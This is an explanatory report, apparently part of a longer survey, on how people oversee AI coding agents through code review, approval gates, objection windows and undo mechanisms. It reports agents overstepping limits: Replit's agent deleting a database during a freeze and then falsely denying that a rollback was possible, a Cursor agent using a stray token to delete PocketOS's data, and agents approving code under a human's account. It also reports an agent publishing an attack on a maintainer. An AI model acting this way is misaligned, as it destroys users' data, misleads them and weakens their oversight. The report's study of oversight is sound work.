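This ranking is unreliable. Claude Code's sample has only 139 pull requests, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 79%. A separate analysis, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), found Claude's pull requests significantly more likely to be merged than those from Cursor, Copilot or Devin. The agents also differ in when a pull request is opened. Copilot opens one before it pushes its changes, so a failed attempt can leave a rejected pull request behind, while a developer using Codex can discard a bad attempt before opening one.

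Merge rates don't measure how often reviewers catch faults, because a project may reject a correct change when nobody wants the feature, or accept a harmful one when nobody notices the fault.

#### How much revision came first

Reviewers seem to go back and forth somewhat more over AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. A round could involve anything from renaming a variable to changing the design. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites earlier work that found revisions to Claude Code's pull requests often brought them into line with a project's own standards. Neither result measures how much of the merged code people had rewritten.

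#### What happened after the merge

A revert undoes a change that passed review, so it is a rough measure of what reviewers missed. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Codex's pull requests had about half the revert rate of human ones, and Devin's had about 1.3 times the human rate. The other three agents' rates were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate.

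*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found that bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines within 180 days of the merge, compared with 2.7% of human-written lines. But agent-written lines survived at least as often overall, because people changed them less for other reasons, such as adding features.

The two studies are compatible, since a fault can be worth fixing without being bad enough to undo the whole change. Results also depend on what researchers count. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compares studies that counted lines, files, commits or whole pull requests, over periods from three days to at least five months. When Popescu and colleagues counted whole commits, all added lines survived more often in human commits than in any agent's, though the differences were small.

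The evidence doesn't show that merged agent code is much worse than human code. It also can't show how much reviewers contributed to the quality of the merged code, because so many of the pull requests had no recorded review.

### More code than people can read

Agents have made code much less work to write, but people don't read it any faster. Anthropic reports merging more than 30,000 changes a day, according to Manji. Apache's web server received roughly that many in the entire decade that Rigby and colleagues studied. If people spent two minutes on each of Anthropic's changes, they would need 1,000 hours a day.

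Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude produces about 80% of the code Anthropic merges, while human engineers keep final approval. At this volume, they can't read everything closely. Manji says they review what a change is meant to do instead of every line. Anthropic has also moved its automated testing to between merge and deployment, so a bad change can enter the shared code, but the tests can still catch it before it reaches customers.

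Individual developers are also submitting more. Epoch AI, a research group, asked AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to write each change merged into the public code of Codex. By this measure, the project's 41 core contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. The estimates are rough, and people without AI would have built less or built it differently, but reviewers still have more to check from those days than one person could have typed in a day.

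After Bashi AI began enforcing approvals, the typical time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 hour to 21.7 hours. Manji doesn't attribute the whole increase to review, because the team also changed its tests and nearly tripled its weekly merges. The delay may be acceptable for a new feature, but in the billing job it would mean charging customers the tax twice for almost another day.

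Reviewers under this pressure can respond by reading less of each change. *Habituation at the Gate* found that people who review many agent pull requests approve more of them and comment less. Reviewers can also hand part of the reading to another AI.

### Agents that review agents

*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites research finding that automated review has overtaken human review in projects that have adopted coding agents. Cloudflare says on its blog that it runs up to seven specialised AI reviewers on each proposed change, covering areas such as security and performance. In August 2026 GitHub (2026) extended its AI reviewer to pull requests opened by bots, including its own coding agent. Copilot can now both write and review a change, and since September it can supply a required approval if an administrator allows it.

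AI reviewers find faults that people would probably miss. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a routine-looking one-line change to a live service, of a kind that normally gets quick approval. The AI reviewer flagged it as critical because it would have broken the service's login checks. Anthropic also reports that its engineers mark fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. That suggests the tool raises few false alarms, assuming engineers bother to mark them, but it doesn't show how many faults the tool misses.

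*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes furthest in favour of this arrangement, arguing that agents can now meet every stated goal of code review faster than people can. It would keep human review for high-stakes changes, including security-critical code and changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. It is hard to tell which changes those are. Anthropic's one-line change looked harmless until it was examined, and an agent that hasn't been told about a requirement can't flag a change for violating it.

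Older field data weakly favour keeping people involved. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects merged 45.2% of the pull requests reviewed only by AI tools and 68.4% of those reviewed only by humans. On this basis, the study argues for using AI reviewers alongside people, not in place of them. But maintainers may spend their time reviewing changes they already want, in which case human review would not be the cause of the higher merge rate.

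Anthropic tells customers in its course material that AI findings do not approve or block a pull request by themselves, and that a person designated as the code's owner must still approve it.

#### Approvals that nobody can trace

At Bashi AI, a rule requiring human approval weakened without anyone changing it. Manji, the company's technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions through his own GitHub account. One of them reviewed colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals in his name. Manji had made some of these decisions himself and left others to the session, but he kept no record of which were which.

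Excluding routine updates by a bot, all 263 merges into the main code from October 3 to 16, 2026, had passed their tests and had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, or 27%, the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. An agent had also worked on at least 57 of those 71 changes. GitHub recorded each of these approvals as Manji's. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production.

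Manji cautions that human judgment was not necessarily missing in all 71 cases, since he may have decided some of them himself. The other 192 reviews were not purely human either. One of the two engineers reported using agents to read the changes and draft reviews, then checking their findings before posting. That is a real human check, but it is weakest for problems the agents never mentioned.

Both engineers said review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or extreme values. One found a test that failed in three of five runs on their own machine even though the automated checks had passed. Reading the diff alone added little, and an AI reviewer can do that.

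Before steady enforcement began on October 3, the gate also failed when people and agents suspended the rule during urgent security work, and when a script recorded failed tests as passing. Manji's agents could change the rule because they used his account, which had permission to do so. He recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from named people, and letting only people change the settings. The company had not yet tried these measures when he wrote.

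### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The company's shopping site had suffered four serious incidents in a week, including one in which customers couldn't check out or see prices (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The newspaper also described an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, about using a regular operations meeting to introduce extra safeguards, including the sign-off (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

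In a statement that *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates to March 11, Amazon denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon also says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims. Other outlets, including eWeek, reported that the requirements were already in force, but the public evidence doesn't establish that Amazon ever adopted them.

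If Amazon's account is right, a sign-off might not have prevented the incident. A senior engineer reviewing the work could have caught the bad advice if it had led to a code change and the reviewer knew the wiki was out of date. If the engineer who followed the advice acted directly on a live system, there would have been no code change to review.

A company that adopts such a rule also has to know which changes are AI-assisted. Manji attributes 657 of Bashi AI's pull requests to agents, but 428 of them had no marker showing this. He attributed those to agents because they came from his own account, which his agents used for nearly everything. A senior reviewer who relied on the markers would have identified about a third of the 657.

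## Objection windows, interruption and undoing

Aviation researchers distinguish two ways for a person to supervise automation. In management by consent, the automation proposes an action and waits for the operator to agree, while in management by exception, it acts unless the operator steps in. Approval prompts and required code reviews are examples of management by consent. Examples of management by exception include Level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, Apache's lazy consensus, and letting an agent run while an engineer watches, ready to press Escape.

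Management by exception takes less of the operator's time, but it works only if the operator notices a problem soon enough. Suppose the customer email in the billing job waits in a one-hour objection window, and the engineer checks messages every two hours. If notices arrive at random times, half the windows will close before the engineer sees the notice. A two-hour window would solve this but would delay every correct email by another hour.

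Even an operator who is watching has to decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied proposals to give aircraft more freedom over their flight paths and leave air traffic controllers to manage the exceptions. For one experiment they taught working controllers, pilots and dispatchers the rules of such a system. A controller who intervenes early may overrule a crew whose plan would have worked, but waiting for clear evidence of a conflict leaves less time to resolve it. An engineer watching the billing agent has the same problem. An odd-looking database query may be a sensible check, but by the time the engineer can tell, the agent may have deleted something.

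### Pilots who let the wrong action through

Management by consent avoids the timing problem because the automation waits for the operator's consent, but the operator must still understand what the automation is about to do. Olson and Sarter (2001) tested this in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who flew eight descent scenarios while responding to air traffic control instructions.

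Each scenario contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction combined incompatible goals, and in others, the aircraft's automation carried out the instruction inappropriately. The study also examined the effects of time pressure and display design.

The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the automation. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation carried out an instruction, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next.

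Similarly, an engineer who approves a plan to fix the sales tax checks for the fix but may not think to check for an unrequested change to old invoices. But every scenario in the experiment contained a conflict, so the results don't show how often pilots would have objected to something harmless. They also don't show that management by exception would have worked better, because pilots who can't predict the automation would presumably also struggle to interrupt it in time.

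### From approving to interrupting

As Claude Code users gain experience, they seem to move from approving actions beforehand towards intervening only when needed. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, that share had risen to over 40%.

Experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic's explanation is that people who approve every step rarely need to interrupt, while people who let the agent run step in when something goes wrong.

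That is plausible, but Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The heavy users at the high end of the curve may also have been more willing from the start to let an agent run. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out had averaged about five a day.

The 9% also doesn't measure how often users prevented damage. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. In the largest group (32%), users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, users already had enough help to continue on their own. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the study doesn't include a count.

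Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Safin and Balta call this kind of pause an escalation, as opposed to a checkpoint, which halts the work at a fixed step however confident the agent is. Escalation takes little of the user's attention, but it fails when the agent is confident and wrong. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

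#### Longer runs

Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the turn length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from just under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes. It fell somewhat after mid-January. The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

The increase in turn length was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models explain all of it. Users may have grown to trust the tool more or given it more ambitious work. Turn length is also a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model can do the same unsupervised work in less time.

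Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The study can't separate the effect of better models from that of more skilled users.

#### Human involvement and irreversible actions

Anthropic looked beyond its own coding product by sampling 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude. It estimated that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, and that 73% had a human in the loop. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Humans were involved in 67% of calls on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones.

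Claude made all these classifications, and privacy rules prevented researchers from inspecting the underlying data. When they checked Claude's judgments on data they could read, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. However, customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. A human "in the loop in some way" also may not have been able to stop the call.

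The sample is also weak because it covers a single provider, gives extra weight to work that involves many calls, and mixes real actions with tests and simulations. The auto-approval figures date from when Claude Code asked for permission by default, which it no longer does.

The 0.8% rate, about 8,000 of the sampled calls, is less reassuring for a whole task than for a single action. If a task took 100 calls and each had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of tasks would contain at least one irreversible action. The true share is probably lower, because irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work. A classifier given only one call also can't detect whether a backup exists, so it may be wrong about whether a deletion is permanent.

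### How undoing works

To deal with actions that have already taken effect, a company needs some way to undo them, and the available methods protect different things.

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Full copies are slow and take up space, so many systems use copy-on-write, in which copies share data and the system stores only later changes. Neon, which supplies databases for apps built on the coding platform Replit, uses this method and typically keeps up to seven days of history. Restoring a snapshot discards any good work done since it was taken. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) reports that a user of the coding agent Aider ran its undo command on a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted work.

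Version control can undo changes more selectively. In Git, the usual system for code, an engineer can add a commit that cancels one earlier change and keeps later work, as long as that work doesn't depend on the change. But Git covers only the files it tracks, and a harness may not revert everything its agents did. Hapuarachchi describes a user of Kilo Code, another coding agent, who found that its revert function undid the main agent's edits but not those of the helper agents it had started.

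A staged release limits how many people a fault reaches before someone notices it. The company could give the new billing program to 1% of its customers, check their bills and then extend it to the rest. With 10,000 customers, a fault caught at the first stage would mean 100 wrong bills. The company could also switch back quickly, because the old program is still running for everyone else.

Databases have long offered transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Until someone commits the transaction, the database can roll back the changes and restore the earlier state. *Cordon* (2026) applies the idea to agents' tool use by holding back effects until a group of actions is complete. In 15 trials with scripted actions and no model, its median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds. So speed isn't usually the obstacle, but a transaction can only hold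 back effects that pass through it.

For effects outside the company's control, the only remaining option is a compensating action. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem described a systematic version called a saga, in which each step of a long job has a matching action that makes up for it. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies this method to agents by keeping a log and compensating for the most recent action first. The order matters if, for example, the billing agent creates a credit and then sends an invoice that relies on it, because the company should cancel the invoice before it removes the credit.

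Some systems combine these methods. Planarian, described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), takes snapshots of local files and records compensating actions for changes made elsewhere, then replays those actions during a rollback. Rollback works for those outside changes only if a compensating action exists and succeeds. A refund is more likely to succeed than an apology, which depends on how the customer takes it.

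### GoEX and checking after execution

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe an early system for agents and argue that people should judge an agent's results instead of its code. They say this "post-facto validation" is often much easier than checking a proposed action, because people find unfamiliar code hard to understand. They compare it to tasting a cake instead of reading the recipe, but concede that checking the process may be better for an audit report.

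If a user asks for a Slack message, GoEX goes through roughly these steps:

1. It searches the request for the name of a service and releases only the passwords or keys for that service.
2. The model writes the command that sends the message, or picks one from a list the developer has supplied.
3. GoEX runs the command in a container, a type of sandbox.
4. The user looks at the result and decides whether to keep it.
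5. If the user wants it undone, GoEX looks up a matching undo command in a table or has the model write one, and records whether it worked.

Patil and colleagues admit that an undo command written by the model is not guaranteed to work. They let the model be wrong "at most once", since the table then steers later users away from a reversal that failed. One failure may be acceptable for a Slack message but not for a payroll database. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to actions they know how to reverse.

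For databases, GoEX offers two kinds of undo. With reversal, the agent's change takes effect and the model writes a second command to cancel it. GoEX tests this command on a small imitation of the database before using it. Other people can keep working, but the second command may be wrong. With versioning, GoEX holds the transaction open until the user decides whether to keep the change. This guarantees a clean return to the earlier state, but other users may have to wait.

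Versioning is closer to prior approval than the term "post-facto" suggests, because the change isn't permanent until the user commits it. Only reversal lets the user veto a change after it has taken effect.

GoEX also limits the damage from actions that nobody can undo. A user might let the agent read emails but not send them, or order a pizza but not use a bank account. Patil and colleagues needed such limits because an undo button wouldn't help in their main example, where an assistant sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. But the check on credentials is crude, because if a user asks for an email to a colleague, a rule that releases the email password can't stop the agent from choosing the wrong colleague.

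### How often recovery works

Patil and colleagues published a design but did not measure how often its undo function succeeded. Researchers have since measured several kinds of recovery, and their results vary widely depending on what they count.

STRATUS, a team of agents that repairs cloud services, is among the more encouraging cases. *POLAR* (2026) reports that STRATUS keeps a stack of its actions, which a separate undo agent can reverse. The system keeps or abandons a repair based on a measure of severity. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that on two benchmarks STRATUS fixed problems at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. Undoing failed repairs may have helped by letting it try again from a safe state, but the figure doesn't measure how often reversals succeeded.

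#### When the confirmation gets lost

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests a common problem in which an action succeeds but its confirmation never arrives. If an agent charges a customer $1,200 and the connection drops before the receipt arrives, retrying may charge the customer twice.

Each test paired a run in which the confirmation went missing with an otherwise identical fault-free run. Across 2,880 pairs covering 12 workflows, the agents completed 83.5% of the fault-free runs. Where they did, they completed the matching run with the missing confirmation only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply retried produced duplicate effects in 53.3% of their trials.

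One remedy is an idempotency key, a label on a request that lets the server recognise a repeat and avoid carrying it out twice. On the three workflows whose servers checked these keys, agents using them always recovered. Many other servers ignored the keys, so over all 12 workflows the recovery rate rose only from 42.8% to 53.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent's ability to recover therefore depends partly on services its owner doesn't control.

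The main experiment used two small open models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current agents. But Sah and colleagues found the same gap between ordinary success and recovery in newer commercial models.

#### Repairs that cause harm

An agent's attempt to recover from a failure can make things worse. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) searched recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, for cases in which an agent wrote a program that failed after it had already changed something. For example, a program might add an item to a shopping cart and save an address, then crash while placing the order.

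They estimate that a harmful recovery followed 24.6% of the partial failures they could confirm, with a 95% interval of 15.6% to 34.4%. Two thirds of these recoveries repeated an action that had already worked. In others, the agent emptied a cart the user had filled before the run or ordered the wrong product. The full sample contained 51 harmful recoveries, including some after failures the researchers couldn't confirm. In 49 of the 51, the harm remained when the run ended.

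Most of the newer runs used one small model in a single configuration, and the older ones used models such as GPT-4 Turbo, so the rate for current agents could be quite different. Trofimov and Novikov also couldn't show that the partial failure caused every mistake, since an agent might have ordered the wrong product anyway. But the results are a reason for a company not to let the same agent handle the repair unsupervised.

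#### Reports from users

Hapuarachchi looked for public reports of recovery in real use across 38 harnesses and other systems for running agents, plus 12 research systems. The study found 128 reports, each about one recovery method in one system.

| Method | Reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
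| Logs used to diagnose and repair | 25 | 7 |
| All methods, including those not shown | 128 | 19 |

Of the rest, 54 reports described a partial recovery, 45 a failure and 10 an unclear outcome. These counts aren't failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 the only evidence from users was GitHub issues, which people file when something breaks. AI agents also did the initial grading, though Hapuarachchi checked every final label.

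The more reliable finding is that none of the 38 systems in practical use had a way to compensate for an agent's effects on outside services, although researchers had tested the idea on benchmarks. Hapuarachchi, who co-wrote the paper on RAC, has a stake in compensation, but others can easily check this finding. A company whose agent emails customers will probably have to plan for itself how to correct mistaken emails.

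#### Choosing among repairs

Even when recovery is possible, people may disagree about what to restore first. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,130 pairwise comparisons of recovery plans. Two people independently rated 130 of the pairs, and their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On average, people preferred quick, targeted repairs to more thorough ones.

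Li and colleagues then trained a model on these preferences and used it to choose among an agent's plans on 50 recovery tasks. Human judges preferred the results to those of the unaided agent by 120 Elo points, or about two wins in every three comparisons. This measures how good people thought the repairs were, not how often they restored the earlier state. The tasks also begin after the harm has been detected, so they don't test detection, which often fails in practice.

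### Two deleted databases

For an engineer who relies on undoing an agent's work, Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for a restorable action lead to a practical checklist:

- Someone notices the problem in time.
- The old state survives somewhere.
- The agent cannot destroy the backup.
- Nobody outside has yet acted on the result.

Two well-known deletions met these conditions to different degrees.

#### Replit, July 2025

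Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with Replit's AI agent when the agent deleted the app's live production database. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) says the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze". SaaStr says it had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but nothing in Replit's system enforced the freeze.

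Lemkin noticed the loss, but the agent falsely told him a rollback was impossible. Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes, as The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out at the time. According to the software writer Vanlightly, Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. SaaStr confirms the recovery and says the false information nearly prevented it.

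The old records probably survived the deletion because Neon kept the database's history separately from its current contents. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also said the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. The app was still under construction, which probably limited how many outsiders the deletion affected.

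Replit responded by separating development databases from those holding live data and keeping the agent out of the live ones by default. Recovery now takes more than one step. According to Replit's *Data recovery* documentation, the two databases have separate recovery methods, and a rollback changes neither by default. A user who clicks "rollback" after a bad session may therefore get the old code back without the old data.

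#### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The founder described the deletion the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

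The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it had a problem with a password or key. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, without realising that it also allowed deletions. Cursor had instructed the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, but this instruction, like Summer Yue's to OpenClaw, was only text that the model could fail to follow.

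Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. By then the backups that PocketOS could reach were also gone, because Railway kept them on the same volume. The newest backup Crane could still restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

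Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. Crane announced the recovery in an April 27 post, which Tom's Hardware reproduces in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway's staff used, but an offsite copy that the agent's token couldn't reach would explain the recovery.

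Railway already had an objection window that would have helped. When someone deleted a volume through its website, Railway kept the data for 48 hours in case they changed their mind. The older API that the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since added one, so a user would now have two days to cancel a similar deletion.

| Condition | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices in time | Yes, though the agent wrongly ruled out a rollback | Yes, within minutes |
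| The old state survives | Yes | Yes, but for days PocketOS had only a three-month-old copy |
| The agent cannot destroy the backup | Apparently met | Not met for backups on the volume, apparently met for an offsite copy |
| Nobody outside has acted on the result | Probably met | Not met, since rental customers arrived the next morning |

PocketOS got its records back, but only after the rental companies' Saturday had been disrupted. Restoring the old backup had also left some newer customers missing from the database while the payment company Stripe continued to bill them. Crane expected that to take weeks to sort out, though he wrote this before the full data came back.

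#### The same host, without a recovery

*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* describes how another, less fortunate Railway customer, docrocket-mad, lost a production database that held bookings and financial records. Someone or something had run a command inside the database that deleted its tables. The customer asked for the same kind of rescue PocketOS had received.

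The reply marked as the solution explained that Railway couldn't restore the data because the customer had no backup. Railway's safeguards covered the loss of a whole storage volume, which is what happened to PocketOS. Here the volume was intact, and the database had carried out a valid command to delete tables. Deleting an entire volume on Railway was therefore easier to reverse than deleting the tables on it. The customer had saved a copy of the damaged files and was trying to rebuild the data from the database's internal log.

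All three deletions were easy to notice. If the billing agent instead entered the wrong tax rate on some customers' records, the company might not find out until those customers complained about their monthly statements. By then, Railway's 48 hours and Neon's seven days of history could have run out.

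## Review before publication

If an engineer restores a deleted database before anyone needs it, the company is back where it started. Deleting a published post rarely undoes its effects, because people may have already read it. Suppose the billing agent posts a public notice that the company overcharged every customer, when the tax fault affected only forty. The company deletes the notice an hour later, but by then hundreds of people have read it, one customer has moved to a competitor, and a trade newsletter has quoted it.

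Removing the text took one click, but that didn't undo its consequences. The company can take compensating actions, such as asking the newsletter for a correction, writing to customers, and offering the lost customer a discount. But it can't force the newsletter to print a correction, and some customers who read the notice will miss the letter. By Waghmare and Sufi's test, a public post stops being restorable once someone reads it, while an edit in a sandbox can stay restorable for weeks.

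This is the main argument for putting the veto before publication. The best measurements of its effects come from Wikipedia, where the authors were human.

### Held edits on Wikipedia

On most Wikipedia editions, an edit appears as soon as its author saves it. Another editor reverts a bad edit, but anyone who opens the article before then sees it. Some editions use the FlaggedRevs extension to hold edits from people the community doesn't yet trust. Readers keep seeing the last approved version until a volunteer approves, rewrites or reverts the new edit. Edits from trusted users still appear immediately. German Wikipedia automatically gives account holders trusted status once they have made at least 300 edits and 30 comments, but people without accounts never qualify.

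Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied 17 language editions that switched the system on. They counted monthly edits to articles from a year before the switch to a year after. Using a model that gave each edition its own trend, they estimated how far the counts jumped at the switch and whether the trend changed afterwards. The study had no comparison group of editions without the system, so other changes made at the same time could have affected the results. But the editions switched on different dates, so one outside event is unlikely to explain the results.

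The table gives the estimated jump for each group of editors in standard deviations, which measure how much an edition's monthly counts usually vary. A "visible" reverted edit is one the public could see before somebody reverted it.

| Editors | Visible reverted edits | All reverted edits | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an account | −1.78 | −0.54 | −0.63 |
| First-time, with an account | −1.76 | +0.02 | about 0 |
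| Returning, with an account | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.29 |
| Everyone | −1.27 | −0.40 | −0.32 |

Visible damage fell sharply among the two groups whose edits the system held. It also fell among returning editors, most of whose edits skip the queue, but that drop could be due to chance. Some of the reduction is built into the system, because an edit that reviewers reject in the queue never becomes visible. But the data also show that reviewers didn't simply approve the bad edits.

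Because the effect is reported in standard deviations, it is hard to tell how much damage readers were spared. A clean drop in an edition's visible reverted edits from 100 a month to 50 would be about two standard deviations, and so would a drop from 100 to zero. The measure also doesn't account for time or audience, so an insult that stayed up for ten seconds on an obscure page counts the same as a hoax that thousands of people read over a month.

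#### Did people stop contributing?

Critics of prior review expect it to drive contributors away, because people like to see their work appear. Edits from people without accounts did fall, by 0.63 standard deviations. Tran and colleagues write that this fall isn't statistically significant after they correct for running several tests, but the p-value in their table is 0.003, below the corrected threshold of 0.00625. The evidence for the fall is stronger than they suggest. Edits from first-time editors with accounts showed no such drop.

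The study also tracked whether nearly two million new editors returned within 60 days. Before the switch, about 67% of registered newcomers whose first edit never became public returned, and the system reduced that rate by only about 2%.

The study gives little support to another hope for prior review, that authors take more care when they know somebody will check their work. The share of edits that others reverted barely changed in any group. However, the model had an 80% chance of detecting an immediate jump of 0.4 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a much smaller effect.

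### What carries over to agents

A review queue hides a bad post from readers if the reviewer recognises that it is bad, no matter who wrote it, so that part of the Wikipedia result should hold for agents. But an agent's bad posts may be harder to recognise. A Wikipedia reviewer usually compares a short change with an existing article, and can reject obvious vandalism at a glance. A reviewer checking an agent's blog post about a person may have to investigate every claim in it.

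The findings on discouragement don't apply to agents. A person whose edits wait days for review may give up, which shortens the queue, but an agent on a schedule will keep submitting until its operator changes its instructions.

Wikipedia's route to trusted status would also need to change. A person usually takes a long time to make 300 edits, and other editors get to know their work in that time. An agent could make that many in a day. Its operator could then switch to a different model or rewrite its instructions, and the account would keep the status that the old configuration had earned. Utah's prescribing pilot also relaxes review based on a record, and it would have the same problem if the company replaced the model after the hundredth patient.

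### The matplotlib post

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun opened a pull request with a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. It ran on OpenClaw, the same software that deleted Summer Yue's emails. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. The agent then published a post attacking him by name and linked to it from the closed request (Willison, 2026).

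Shambaugh refused because Matplotlib required a human in the loop for new code, to limit the burden on its volunteers, and because the project had set this task aside for beginners. He had spent longer writing up the task than it would have taken him to make the change himself. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

#### Where the veto was missing

The veto kept the agent's code out of matplotlib, but no veto applied to its blog. The operator, who came forward anonymously in mid-February, claims he neither asked for the post nor read it before it went up, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He had told the agent to check GitHub for mentions of itself, find projects and open pull requests on a schedule. His own messages were mostly short, such as "Any blog updates?" and "Respond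 how you want."

He ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This protected his files but not the people the agent wrote about, because it could publish through those accounts. He also rotated between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did, which would have made it harder for any of them to notice a problem.

The agent's personality file contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. Its "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information. Like the instructions to Yue's agent and the agent at PocketOS, these were written instructions that the model could fail to follow. A stronger arrangement would let the agent save drafts but give only the operator the password to publish them.

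It is still uncertain how the post came about. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reconstructs the agent's activity and finds that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The post went up eight hours in. That pattern suggests the software was running by itself, but somebody could still have sent it one instruction during the night. Shambaugh believes the operator's denial. Prior approval by an operator protects other people from the agent's mistakes, but if the denial is false, it wouldn't have helped here, because the person holding the veto would have wanted the attack.

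An objection window might not have helped either, since the operator says he gave the agent very little day-to-day guidance. He could have intervened afterwards, but he let the agent run for another six days. He says that when it told him about the negative feedback, he replied, "You should act more professional."

#### What could be reversed

The agent eventually stopped being active on GitHub and its operator apologised, but people had already read its post. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post instead of to his account of events or the full discussion. This is an informal count by the person the agent targeted, but it suggests that many readers saw only one side.

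His main remedy was a compensating action, a reply he spent hours drafting that same day. He thinks it has worked so far. He was unusually well placed to respond because he knew he was dealing with an agent, understood how OpenClaw worked, and had already removed his personal details from data brokers' lists. Someone who found the post a month later, perhaps after losing a job offer, would have had a much harder time.

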